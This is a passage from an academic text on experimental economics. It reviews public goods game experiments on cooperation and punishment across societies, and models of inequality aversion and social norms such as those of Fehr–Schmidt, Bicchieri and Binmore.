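These findings make it unlikely that all cooperation comes from confusion, but they don't resolve the doubt that the experiment with computers casts on the strategy method. If people fill in the same table for a computer as for a person, the table can't by itself show that they care about fairness. They might be following a norm out of habit. In Fehr and Schurtenberger's model, *γ* can represent the discomfort of breaking a habit from social life, and people may apply such a habit to a computer without thinking about who benefits. But habit wouldn't explain why many seemed to expect a profit. Half of the subjects in the 2001 experiment were classified as conditional cooperators, and some of them had probably misunderstood the game.

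### Different beliefs in four countries

In *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used the strategy method to study why people cooperate more in some countries than in others. They ran one-shot games with students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Each student chose a contribution, filled in a table and guessed what the others would contribute on average.

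A student's table and guess together predict her contribution. If she guesses that the others will contribute 8 tokens and has entered 6 in the row for 8, her predicted contribution is 6. These predictions were close to actual contributions in all four countries.

Moroccan and Turkish students contributed less than American and British ones because they expected less from the others. They were about as willing to cooperate, since most students in every country were conditional cooperators and their tables differed little between countries. The students played only once and didn't know who was in their group, so they probably based their expectations on everyday life. In the World Values Survey, 20% of people in Morocco and 14% in Turkey believe that most people are trying to take advantage of them, compared with 6% in the United States and 5% in Britain. Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2019)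 found a similar pattern within Italy, where northerners and southerners were equally willing to match others but northerners expected more cooperation.

The similar tables don't rule out confusion, because students in different countries might misread the same instructions in the same way. The differences in beliefs are more informative, because a player who understands the game and wants only to maximise her earnings has no reason to guess what the others will contribute, yet the students' contributions followed their guesses. If four societies can have nearly the same attitudes but different levels of cooperation, an experimenter who compares only contributions may mistake pessimism about others for selfishness.

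### Whether a norm is at work

If people contribute only because they misunderstand the payoffs, a norm isn't needed to explain their behavior, although a norm from daily life may have caused the misunderstanding. Strategic players don't need to care about a norm either. They contribute because they think others might, and those others may be following a norm.

Conditional cooperation comes closer to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because people's willingness to contribute depends on what they expect others to do. But her definition also requires that people respond to what others think they ought to do, which the strategy method doesn't measure. Someone may match others' contributions only because she hates being exploited. Fehr and Schurtenberger argue that people also share a rule that everyone should contribute at least as much as the others do on average, and they say that several methods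 of measuring norms support this.

If the norm is to contribute as long as others do, contributions can collapse while the norm survives. Someone who contributes less because others have done so is still doing what the norm allows, and will contribute again if she has reason to expect better of the others, as she may when the game is restarted. But in these games she can respond to a free rider only by contributing less herself, which also hurts the people who were still contributing and gives them a reason to cut their own contributions. Later experiments let players pay to punish the free rider instead.

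## Punishment in public goods games across societies

Experimenters added a second stage to each round of the public goods game so that players could punish free riders. Players see what everyone in the group has contributed and can pay to reduce each other's earnings. If people cared only about money, this option would change nothing. In practice it usually raises contributions, but the cost of punishing can leave the group poorer. In some cities students also punished the people who had contributed most.

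### Why the option should change nothing

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used the standard public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and a marginal per capita return of 0.4. In a second stage, each player could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's first-stage earnings. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each and later points cost more, so ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

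If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth earns 44 tokens. If each of the others then assigns her one punishment point, she keeps 30.8, which is less than the 32 she would have earned by contributing. A selfish player who believed this threat would contribute. Full contribution backed by the threat is a Nash equilibrium even among people who care only about money, because nobody has to carry out the threat when everyone contributes.

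Once a player has kept her tokens, anyone who punishes her pays a token and gets nothing back, at least if the players will never meet again. A selfish player would therefore not carry out a threat to punish, so subgame perfection rules the threat out. Selfish players foresee this and contribute nothing, just as they would without the punishment stage. Reasoning backwards from the last round gives the same prediction for groups that stay together for an announced number of rounds.

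### The first experiments

Fehr and Gächter tested this with 112 students, none of them economists. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without it. Like Andreoni, they compared Partners in fixed groups with Strangers in changing ones. The computer listed the other players' contributions in a random order each round, so even Partners could not build individual reputations or punish someone for what he had done in an earlier round.

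| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of Partners contributed everything, whereas 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions also jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment after ten rounds without it, so players evidently expected others to punish before they had seen anyone do so.

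Partners were right to expect punishment for contributing little. A Partner who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which cost her about two-thirds of her earnings. Partners who were punished for contributing less than their full 20 tokens raised their contributions in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

A player who contributes to avoid punishment may be perfectly selfish, since contributing pays once enough people are willing to punish. Punishing is harder to explain by self-interest. In a further version with 48 students, no two people met twice, so a punisher could not benefit later from a free rider's improved behaviour. Players still punished free riders about as heavily as Strangers did, even in the last round, so those who punished cannot have cared only about their own money.

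Fehr and Gächter think the motive is anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. The students' median anger rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4 when the others had contributed only 3 to 7 tokens. Hypothetical anger is weaker evidence than behaviour, but both the anger and the actual punishments rose with the size of the shortfall. In a second experiment, published in 2002, Fehr and Gächter called such behaviour altruistic punishment because the punisher pays and other people benefit.

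Whether groups benefit from punishment depends on how long they play. In the first round, groups with punishment earned roughly 40% less than groups without it. Partners, who stayed in the same group throughout, were ahead by the fourth round and earned about 20% more by the last. Strangers, who were regrouped every round, took nine rounds to get ahead. The later gains arose partly because contributions had collapsed in the groups without punishment.

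### Sixteen cities

Nearly all the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and background. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The contribution stage was the same as in the first experiments, but punishment was simpler. Each deduction point cost the punisher 1 token and the recipient 3, and nobody learned who had punished them.

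People punished free riders fairly similarly in all 16 cities. The large differences were in antisocial punishment, which means paying to punish someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. There was very little of it in Boston, but in some cities students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. The table lists ten of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most.

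| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
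| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when punishment was not possible, but little more than half as much as them when it was. The results without punishment gave no reason to expect this gap.

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. It had no significant effect in the other five. In cities with more antisocial punishment, people contributed less (a rank correlation of −0.90) and free riders raised their contributions less after being punished (−0.87). Among groups within a city, each additional point of antisocial punishment was also associated with average contributions about 1.3 tokens lower, while punishment of free riders was associated with higher contributions.

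Each deduction point reduces the group's earnings by 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the recipient, while each extra token in the pot raises them by only 0.6. A point therefore lowers the group's earnings unless it leads people to contribute at least 6.7 more tokens. In Boston, the increase of 8.7 tokens per player earned each player 5.2 more tokens a round, enough to offset 1.3 points per player. In Athens and Muscat, contributions did not rise, so every point lost the group tokens. Herrmann and colleagues report that with punishment, average earnings in the best-earning and worst-earning pools differed by more than 250 percentage points.

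### Why punish the people who contribute?

Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, and the effect was clear in about half of the cities. They couldn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people may want to earn more than the rest of the group, which is easy when a punishment point costs the victim three times what it costs the punisher. Others may resent people who make them look selfish, or dislike anyone who contributes unusually much or little.

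"Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" relates the differences between cities to two national measures. One is how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging in the World Values Survey. The other is an index of the rule of law, which includes confidence in the police and the courts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either score was lower. The paper concludes that informal punishment works best alongside effective law and does not replace it.

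The evidence for these correlations is weaker than it looks. The regressions use about 20,000 decisions, but the students came from only 15 countries, so each national measure has at most 15 different values. The significance tests allow for similar behaviour within a group of four but not within a country, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Broader theories also have obvious exceptions. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but students in Chengdu did little of it even though China is not a democracy.

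Weber and colleagues also included punishment in their study of students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Antisocial punishment differed little between the four countries, but the American and British students were more likely to expect punishment if they didn't contribute. The earlier study found a large gap in antisocial punishment between Istanbul and Boston, perhaps because its students played ten rounds with the same people, so a few acts of revenge could start a feud. Weber and colleagues' students played only once, so they had no earlier punishment to avenge. If repetition explains the different results, antisocial punishment may reflect how readily people retaliate more than any general dislike of generosity. This is a guess, however, because the two studies used different students.

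### Fourteen features at once

The cities differed in who played, but the rules of the game can also affect whether punishment helps or harms. Most experimenters vary only one or two rules, which makes it hard to tell how the rules interact. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features together, including whether players could punish each other. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and played for up to 30 rounds. Some groups could chat, some could reward each other, and some could see what the others had earned. The study, which *Science* published in April 2026, covered 360 experimental conditions and 147,618 decisions by 7,100 people recruited online.

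The experimenters compared pairs of conditions that were identical except that only one of them allowed punishment. In the first wave they ran 160 such pairs, each condition once. In the second they ran 20 new pairs, with 8 to 12 games in each condition. To compare games with different payoffs, they calculated

normalised efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes).

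In the game with four players and 20 tokens each, the group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes and 128 if everyone contributes all 20. A group that earns 104, halfway between the two, scores 0.5.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. But efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although the second fall was only marginally significant. Without punishment, these groups already contributed far more than Fehr and Gächter's students had, so punishment could not raise contributions as much.

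The estimated effects of punishment varied widely around the averages. In one set of conditions punishment raised efficiency by 43%, from 0.56 to 0.80, and in another it lowered it by 44%, from 0.78 to 0.44. Both figures come from the first wave, in which the researchers ran each condition only once and so had to combine similar conditions into 20 clusters. In the more precise second wave, the results ranged from a 29% gain to a 44% loss. These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because the largest and smallest of 20 estimates are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between conditions account for only 37% of the variation in the second wave's results.

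They then fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to predict how efficient groups with punishment would be in the second. The model explained 53% of the variation. The average guesses of 53 researchers and of 500 members of the public were barely better than predicting the same result every time, and no individual beat the model. The team then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became, to find out which features the model relied on.

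| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled |
|---|---|
| Whether players can communicate | 60% |
| Whether money starts in the pot or with the players | 18% |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% |
| Whether players can reward each other | 4.6% |
| Damage done by each coin spent on punishing | about 0 |

Communication made punishment more beneficial in every setting. It may matter partly because people who talk cooperate more, with or without punishment. The model accounted for the efficiency of the matching group without punishment, but in the first wave that measure came from only one game.

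Other features made punishment more or less beneficial depending on the rest of the rules, though the experiment doesn't show why. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could communicate, and this effect was smaller if they could see each other's earnings. Starting with the money in the pot, so that players had to withdraw what they wanted to keep, made punishment more beneficial if they could withdraw any amount. It made punishment less beneficial if they had to withdraw all or nothing, especially if earnings were visible.

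The finding on length qualifies an earlier result. Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes an experiment by Gächter and two colleagues in which groups played for 50 rounds, and punishment made them better off until earnings fell sharply in the final round. Length alone evidently doesn't guarantee this benefit, but none of Alsobay and colleagues' games lasted more than 30 rounds, so their results don't show what happens in longer games.

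In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns against applying these results directly to policy because such games are very different from vaccination or recycling. The study also held the population constant, so nobody yet knows whether communication would have helped the groups in Athens or Muscat.

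### Punishment can enforce almost anything

In 1992, well before most of these experiments, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had published a model of how punishment evolves. Its title was *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, and the words in brackets are the important ones. Suppose that obeying a rule costs each person *c*, and that each of the other *n* − 1 members of the group takes *s* away from anyone who breaks it. Obeying then pays if

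(*n* − 1) × *s* > *c*.

Punishment can enforce a rule even if the rule benefits no one. Suppose a group of four, playing with the punishments used in the 16 cities, has a rule that everyone must destroy 5 tokens in every round. Each deduction point removes 3 tokens, so if the other three each assign one point to a player who refuses, he loses 9 tokens to save 5. He does better to obey, although the group would be richer without the rule.

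It is unclear why anyone would punish, since a person who obeys the rule but leaves the punishing to others saves money. If everyone did this, the rule would collapse. In Boyd and Richerson's model, people also punish those who fail to punish, so punishing becomes part of the rule. Once nearly everyone obeys, few people are left to punish, so being willing to punish costs little. The willingness to refuse low offers in the ultimatum game can survive for a similar reason.

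Punishment helps to explain why a norm lasts, but gives no reason to think the norm is good. The folk theorem leads to a similar conclusion about repeated games. The experiments in 16 cities fit this view, because contributions with punishment settled at very different levels under identical rules, from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. The low contributions in Athens do not show, however, that students there were enforcing a norm of contributing little. If they had been, the highest contributors should have been punished most. In most cities, people who contributed more received less antisocial punishment, a pattern that looks more like revenge than the enforcement of a rule.

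Competition between groups might still favour good norms, if groups that enforce them prosper and other groups copy or replace them. Gächter and his colleagues thought their 50-round experiment supported this idea. In a passage quoted in the magazine Reason, they note that punishment must raise a group's average earnings as well as its contributions for this to work. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, punishment lowered earnings on average but raised them in some conditions, so competition would favour punishment in some conditions and work against it in others.

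### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that the experiments show what people do when an experimenter gives them a way to punish, but don't show that such punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. He found little evidence in the anthropological record of individuals making substantial sacrifices to punish free riders. People in small societies mostly gossip about, mock or avoid offenders, which requires little sacrifice, or act together so that no single person bears the burden.

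Some of Fehr and Gächter's examples fit his description. During the British miners' strike of 1984, communities boycotted shops and expelled strike-breakers from football teams and choirs. Their other main example, the American fuel shortage of 1979, is closer to the laboratory experiments. Drivers fought with people who jumped the queue, and one person was shot dead. Drivers who attack a stranger in a queue run a serious risk and are unlikely to meet him again. But a few violent incidents don't show that queues depend on people willing to attack queue-jumpers.

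Defenders of the experiments replied that effective punishment should be rare, because people who expect it behave well. Guala answered that they could not fairly count both the presence and the absence of punishment as evidence for their view. His complaint is reasonable if we can only observe a peaceful community, but an experimenter can also remove the option to punish. When Fehr and Gächter did this after ten rounds, contributions dropped at once, which is good evidence that the threat of punishment had kept them higher. A comparable field test would be to find places where people lost the means to punish and see whether cooperation declined.

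Others replied with cases from the field. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) described how the Turkana, herders in Kenya without a central authority, deal with men who desert or show cowardice on raids. The community discusses the case, and if it finds the man guilty, men of his own age group beat him. This is real punishment for free riding, and the men who carry it out need not be the ones he harmed. But they act after a public decision and with the community's support, which reduces the risk of retaliation and so supports part of Guala's argument. In most laboratory games, each player decides whether to punish without talking to the others. Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment did more good when players could talk, and people who talk first can agree on who deserves it.

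## First defence of equilibrium: fairness and norms in the payoffs

People who refuse a low offer or pay to punish a stranger lose money, but they may care enough about fairness, or about following a norm, that this is still their best response to what others do. In that case the experiments show that people are not selfish, but don't refute the idea of equilibrium. This defence is useful only if its supporters can say in advance what people want and how much they want it.

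### Which game are people playing?

In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) distinguishes a game from what he calls a game protocol. The protocol consists of the possible moves and the money each player gets at the end, both of which the experimenter controls. A game also includes how each player ranks the possible outcomes, which experimenters usually assume instead of measuring.

His example is a small ultimatum game over $100. The proposer can offer $50 or $10, and the responder can refuse only the $10. The game can end in an equal split, an unequal split or a refusal. Leaving out ties, each player can rank these three outcomes in six ways, so the same protocol could be any of 36 games. Suppose the responder would rather get nothing than accept $10. A proposer who knows this offers $50, even if he cares only about money, and that offer is the subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. An experimenter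 who assumed that both players cared only about money would count the $50 offer as a violation of equilibrium.

The experimenter can predict the unequal split only by assuming that the responder prefers $10 to nothing. Many responders clearly do not, so Weibull thinks the early tests were unnecessary. He would have learned more from experiments designed to find out what the players wanted.

His players rank whole courses of play, not just final sums, so they can also care about intentions. Responders do this when they refuse an offer more often because the proposer passed up an equal split. This makes it harder to reason backwards from the end of the game. A theorist can't analyse the responder's decision on its own, because what she wants may depend on options the proposer did not take.

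Weibull suggests asking subjects to rank the courses of play, telling everyone the rankings, and repeating this until nobody wants to change theirs. But a responder who expects to play afterwards has a reason to lie, because she may get a better offer if she claims she would refuse $10. Subjects may also never stop changing their rankings. He imagines two siblings, of whom the younger wants whatever the older wants, while the older wants to be different. Whenever they learn each other's rankings, one of them changes his own, so there may be no fixed game to analyse. He expects this to be rare in economic life, but thinks ultimatum and dictator games may be among the worst cases.

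In an experiment, Christoph Brunner, Florian Kauffeldt and Hannes Rau (2021) measured how subjects ranked the payoffs to themselves and others, and used the rankings to find the equilibria of the games they were really playing. Subjects played equilibrium strategies more often when they knew each other's preferences. But they were even more likely to use simple rules, such as choosing the strategy with the best worst case. Wrong assumptions about what people want therefore explain some, but not all, of the failures of equilibrium.

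### A price on inequality

Most economists who take up this defence do not measure every player's ranking. They assume a simple form of fairness and check whether it fits. In Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, some people are selfish and others dislike inequality between themselves and the people they are playing with. For two players, if *x* is a player's own money and *y* is the other's, her utility is

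*u* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The parameter *α* measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other player, and *β* how much she dislikes having more. Economists often call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than *α*. Someone with an *α* of 1 would give up $1 to take $2 away from a richer player. Someone who is ahead and has a *β* of 0.5 doesn't mind whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player.

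In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer offers a share *s* of less than half. The responder's utility is *s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*) if she accepts and 0 if she refuses, so she refuses any share below

*α*/(1 + 2*α*).

This threshold is 20% when *α* is one-third, 33% when it is 1 and 44% when it is 4. It never reaches half, so she always accepts an equal split. A proposer with a *β* above 0.5 offers half because he prefers to share. One with a lower *β* wants to keep as much as he can, but has to consider which offers the responder might refuse.

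The same preferences can also produce very unequal results. In Roth and colleagues' market game, competition between buyers gave the seller almost everything. A buyer who hates inequality can't prevent this alone, but by slightly outbidding the others he earns some money and gets ahead of the buyers who lost. Fehr and Schmidt prove that the seller gets everything in equilibrium, whatever the buyers' values of *α* and *β*.

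They also suggest a test in which the seller can accept any bid and the successful buyer can then cancel the deal. Selfish buyers would never cancel, so the result should not change. But an envious buyer left with almost nothing might cancel to stop the seller from getting everything, so the seller may do better to accept an equal split.

The dictator game is harder for the model. A dictator who keeps a share *x* of at least half has a utility of

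*x* − *β*(2*x* − 1) = *β* + (1 − 2*β*)*x*.

If *β* is below 0.5, this rises with *x*, so he keeps everything. If it is above 0.5, he gives away half. He gives something in between only if *β* is exactly 0.5, yet about two-fifths of the dictators in Engel's pooled data gave an amount other than nothing, half or everything. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge the problem and suggest that some people's dislike of being ahead is not linear. If that dislike grows faster as the gap widens, a dictator may well give $2 out of $10. But a more flexible formula can fit more results, which makes it harder to refute.

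### Contributions and punishment

With more than two players, each player compares herself with every other player and averages the results. Suppose everyone in a public goods game contributes the same amount and one player withholds a token. If the marginal per capita return is *m*, she gains 1 − *m* tokens but gets one token ahead of everyone else, which costs her *β*. She therefore withholds it if

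*β* + *m* < 1.

If others contribute less than she does, withholding also reduces her envy, so a player whose *β* is below this threshold contributes nothing, whatever the others do. With a marginal per capita return of 0.4, a player needs a *β* of at least 0.6 to contribute.

If all four players have a *β* above 0.6, every equal contribution from 0 to 20 tokens is an equilibrium. The model doesn't determine which one they will choose, so a norm could still help them coordinate.

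Free riders make these equilibria harder to sustain. If *k* of the *n* players contribute nothing, a contributor who withholds a token also catches up with the free riders. She keeps contributing only if

*k*/(*n* − 1) ≤ (*m* + *β* − 1)/(*α* + *β*).

With ten players, a marginal per capita return of 0.75, and contributors whose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.219. The left-hand side is 0.111 with one free rider and 0.222 with two, so the contributors will keep contributing if there is one free rider but not if there are two. In the standard game with four players and a return of 0.4, the right-hand side is always below 0.2 and the left-hand side is 0.333 with one free rider, so one is enough to stop everyone from contributing.

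The model can also explain why people punish free riders. Suppose three players contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes nothing. As in the experiments in 16 cities, each deduction point costs the punisher 1 token and the free rider 3. If only one contributor assigns a point, she reduces the free rider's lead over her by 2 tokens but falls 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. These effects cancel out, so she is worse off by the token she spent, however large *α* is. If the other two also assign a point each, she does better by joining them as long as *α* + *β* is above 1.5.

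However, the model can't explain antisocial punishment. Someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher has earned no more than her, so taking money from him only increases the inequality she is supposed to dislike. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but leave such people out because they would have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games in their paper. In cities such as Athens and Muscat, the punishment of high contributors had a large effect.

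### How well does the model fit?

To show that one population could produce the results of several games, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people had a *β* of 0, 30% had 0.25 and 40% had 0.6. They also assumed values of *α* between 0 and 4. If we draw groups of four at random from this population, everyone will have a *β* of 0.6 in fewer than 3% of the groups. With a marginal per capita return of 0.4, almost every group should therefore contribute nothing unless players can punish. This prediction fits the last round of most experiments much better than it fits the first round or games that people play only once.

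In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?* (2010), Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued that the parameters had been too easy to adjust for the good fit to count as a successful prediction. According to the model, a proposer who offers exactly half must have a *β* of at least 0.5, but the exact value can't be inferred from his offer. That value matters a great deal in the public goods game, where, at a return of 0.4, someone with a *β* of 0.55 always free rides, while someone with 0.6 is just willing to contribute if everybody else does.

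The two economists rejected the criticism in the same journal. They defended the 1999 exercise as showing that one simple set of preferences was consistent with the main results, and cited later experiments on contracts as further support. This was valuable, because it is not obvious that the same people would split money equally in one game and accept extreme inequality in another. But Binmore and Shaked were right that it was a weak test, since the ultimatum results were also consistent with values of *β* that would have given wrong predictions for the public goods games.

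Engelmann and Strobel's *Preferences over Income Distributions* (2007) surveys experiments that test such models more directly. In one of their own experiments, published in 2004, a dictator chose how much two other people would get. Her own payoff was fixed, and nobody could respond to her choice. The table shows two of the games, each with 30 dictators and payoffs in German marks.

| Dictator's position | First person | Dictator | Third person | Dictators who chose this |
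|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 16 | 8 | 5 | 21 |
| In the middle | 13 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| In the middle | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorest | 14 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Poorest | 11 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Poorest | 8 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

In both games, the model predicts that anyone who dislikes inequality will choose the last option. In the first game, that option brings the richest person's payoff closest to the dictator's but leaves both other people as poor as possible, and only one dictator chose it. In the second, most dictators preferred to increase the total payoff, even though they were the poorest and could have reduced inequality at no cost to themselves.

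Most of these dictators were first-year students of economics or business, so the result may not hold for everyone. When Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt repeated two of the games in the series, people who didn't study economics chose the more equal division significantly more often. In their survey, Engelmann and Strobel find that many dictators care about the total payoff and the worst-off person. But people differ widely, and most of the models fail at least some important tests.

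An average can also fit well while the model is wrong about individuals. Mariana Blanco, Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann therefore had the same people play several games. To measure *β*, they asked 72 people to choose between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing, and a division that gave both of them £*x*. If someone is indifferent between these, then 20 − 20*β* = *x*, so

*β* = 1 − *x*/20.

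Someone who switches to the equal division at £12, for example, has a *β* of 0.4. Two people preferred the equal division even when it gave both players nothing.

The researchers measured *α* from the same people's decisions as responders in the ultimatum game. In 38% of cases *β* was larger than *α*, contrary to the model's assumption. They reported in 2011 that the model predicted average behaviour in other games fairly well but predicted each person's behaviour much less well. Linda Kamas and Anne Preston found a similar problem in ten dictator games with three players. About 27% of people consistently chose as if they disliked inequality, but about three-quarters of these people appeared to have a larger *α* than *β* in some games and the reverse in others.

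### Writing the norm into the utility function

In the model of inequality aversion, a person's *α* and *β* stay the same whatever she expects others to do. Bicchieri and Sontuoso argue that such stable preferences are different from social norms, which depend on expectations. Bicchieri's 2006 utility function reflects this:

*U* = *π* − *kL*.

Here *π* is a player's material payoff and *k* is how much she cares about the norm. *L* is the largest loss any one player suffers because somebody broke the norm, and is zero if nobody did.

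Suppose the norm in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if the other player does. In Lahno's version, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3 but reduces the other player's payoff by 3, so her utility is 5 − 3*k*. She does better to cooperate if *k* is above two-thirds. If the other player defects, the norm does not require her to cooperate, and she does better to defect as well. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, so her best choice depends on what she expects the other player to do.

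This gives the model a prediction that inequality aversion lacks. A dictator who dislikes inequality should give the same amount whatever she learns about other dictators, while one who follows a norm should give less if she learns that others don't follow it. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested this in *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009). They told dictators what earlier dictators had done, what those earlier dictators thought people ought to do, or both. When the two messages conflicted, what others had done predicted giving better than what they had approved of. The dictators evidently responded to expectations, as people following a norm should.

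Several rules could often apply to the same situation, such as splitting equally, maximising the total or returning a favour. In a later version of the model, Bicchieri and Sontuoso let players assign a probability to each action that one of these rules recommends. A player then works out what the others could have expected to earn, and suffers if her choice leaves them with less. This version adds up everyone's losses instead of counting only the largest, but the player ignores these losses unless she believes that everyone else will follow some rule.

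In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) tried to measure how much people care about norms in general. In their model, a person's utility is her money minus a penalty that grows as her action gets further from what the norm requires. The penalty also depends on how much she cares about following norms.

To measure this, they had subjects guide a figure across a computer screen past five red traffic lights. The rule in the instructions was to wait at each light until it turned green. Subjects lost money with every second they took, but could ignore the lights without being punished or harming another player. Many subjects waited, although someone who cared only about money would never stop. Under Bicchieri's function, nobody would stop either, however large their *k*, because breaking the rule causes no other player a loss.

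Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then compared how long people waited with how they behaved in four games:

- **Public goods game.** The researchers grouped people who had waited a long time together, and did the same with those who had not, without telling them. The rule-followers kept up their contributions much better than the rule-breakers.
- **Dictator game.** Rule-followers gave more.
- **Ultimatum game.** Rule-followers demanded more before they would accept, but did not make clearly higher offers.
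- **Trust game.** One player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Rule-followers returned more.

If people waited at the lights because they were generally kind, we would expect them to give more as dictators, but not to be more willing to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game, since a refusal takes money from the proposer. A concern for norms explains both. It also explains why proposers differed less, because even a proposer who doesn't care about norms has to worry about a refusal.

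Still, people may have waited because they wanted to please the experimenter, who had written the rule. The same wish could make them more generous in a dictator game, although it is a less natural explanation for refusing low offers. The researchers also used Krupka and Weber's method to check what people regarded as appropriate in the games, so they did not have to infer the norms from behaviour alone.

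### Does equilibrium still explain the norm?

These models can describe norm-following as an equilibrium, but only by assuming that the norm already exists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation is an equilibrium because both players care about a norm of cooperation. The calculation explains why they comply when they expect each other to, but not why they have this norm instead of another or why they care about it.

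Lahno's thesis that every effective norm is an equilibrium then rules out very little. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model, following a rule that everyone must destroy 5 tokens is an equilibrium if people care about the rule enough. Bicchieri's function is more restrictive, because it gives weight to a rule only if breaking it harms another player, but the theorist still has to supply the rule. Being an equilibrium in either model also doesn't justify a norm, because people may care deeply about a rule that makes all of them worse off.

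This objection doesn't defeat the whole explanation, because a theory of compliance can still predict when people will stop following a norm. If the payoff for defecting alone in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 5 to 8, a player needs a *k* above 1.67 to cooperate, rather than above 0.67, so fewer people should cooperate. And because mutual defection is also an equilibrium, cooperation may collapse when people lose confidence that others will cooperate, even if they care about the norm as much as before.

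The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a theorist can estimate how much people care about a norm in one setting and use that estimate to predict what they will do in another. If she has to keep the same value in both settings, the prediction can fail, and it often did for individuals when Blanco and colleagues tested inequality aversion. Norm-based models have done somewhat better. Krupka and Weber could use roughly the same value across several dictator experiments, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found that behaviour at the traffic lights was related to behaviour in all four of their games. But finding a correlation between two tasks is an easier test than predicting how much each person will give, as Blanco and colleagues tried to do.

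This reply shows that the models can have real content, but even a perfect measurement of *k* would not explain where the norm came from. Proposers in Lamalera and among the Machiguenga made very different offers, and a model that takes a different norm as given for each society can describe this difference but not explain it. To explain the norm, a theorist would have to show how people could start and keep following it before they cared about it for its own sake.

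## Second defence of equilibrium: norms as solutions to repeated games

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that norms can last even if nobody cares about them for their own sake. In daily life people deal with the same neighbours, customers and colleagues repeatedly, and someone who cheats them today loses their cooperation tomorrow. In the laboratory people often meet a stranger only once, but they bring their everyday habits with them. On this view assumption (d) is false, because players do not treat the laboratory game as the whole game. The norms they follow are still equilibria, but of the repeated games they play outside the laboratory.

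### Habits from everyday life

Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, illustrates the view with a memory from Binmore's childhood, when he wondered why a shopkeeper who already had his money still handed over the sweets. The shopkeeper would probably say that it was the right thing to do, and mean it. But if he cheated a child, he would lose more than one customer, because the child would tell everybody. Binmore wants to explain why the habit of honesty survives, not what the shopkeeper is thinking. If shopkeepers could get rich by cheating children, Binmore would expect the habit to die out.

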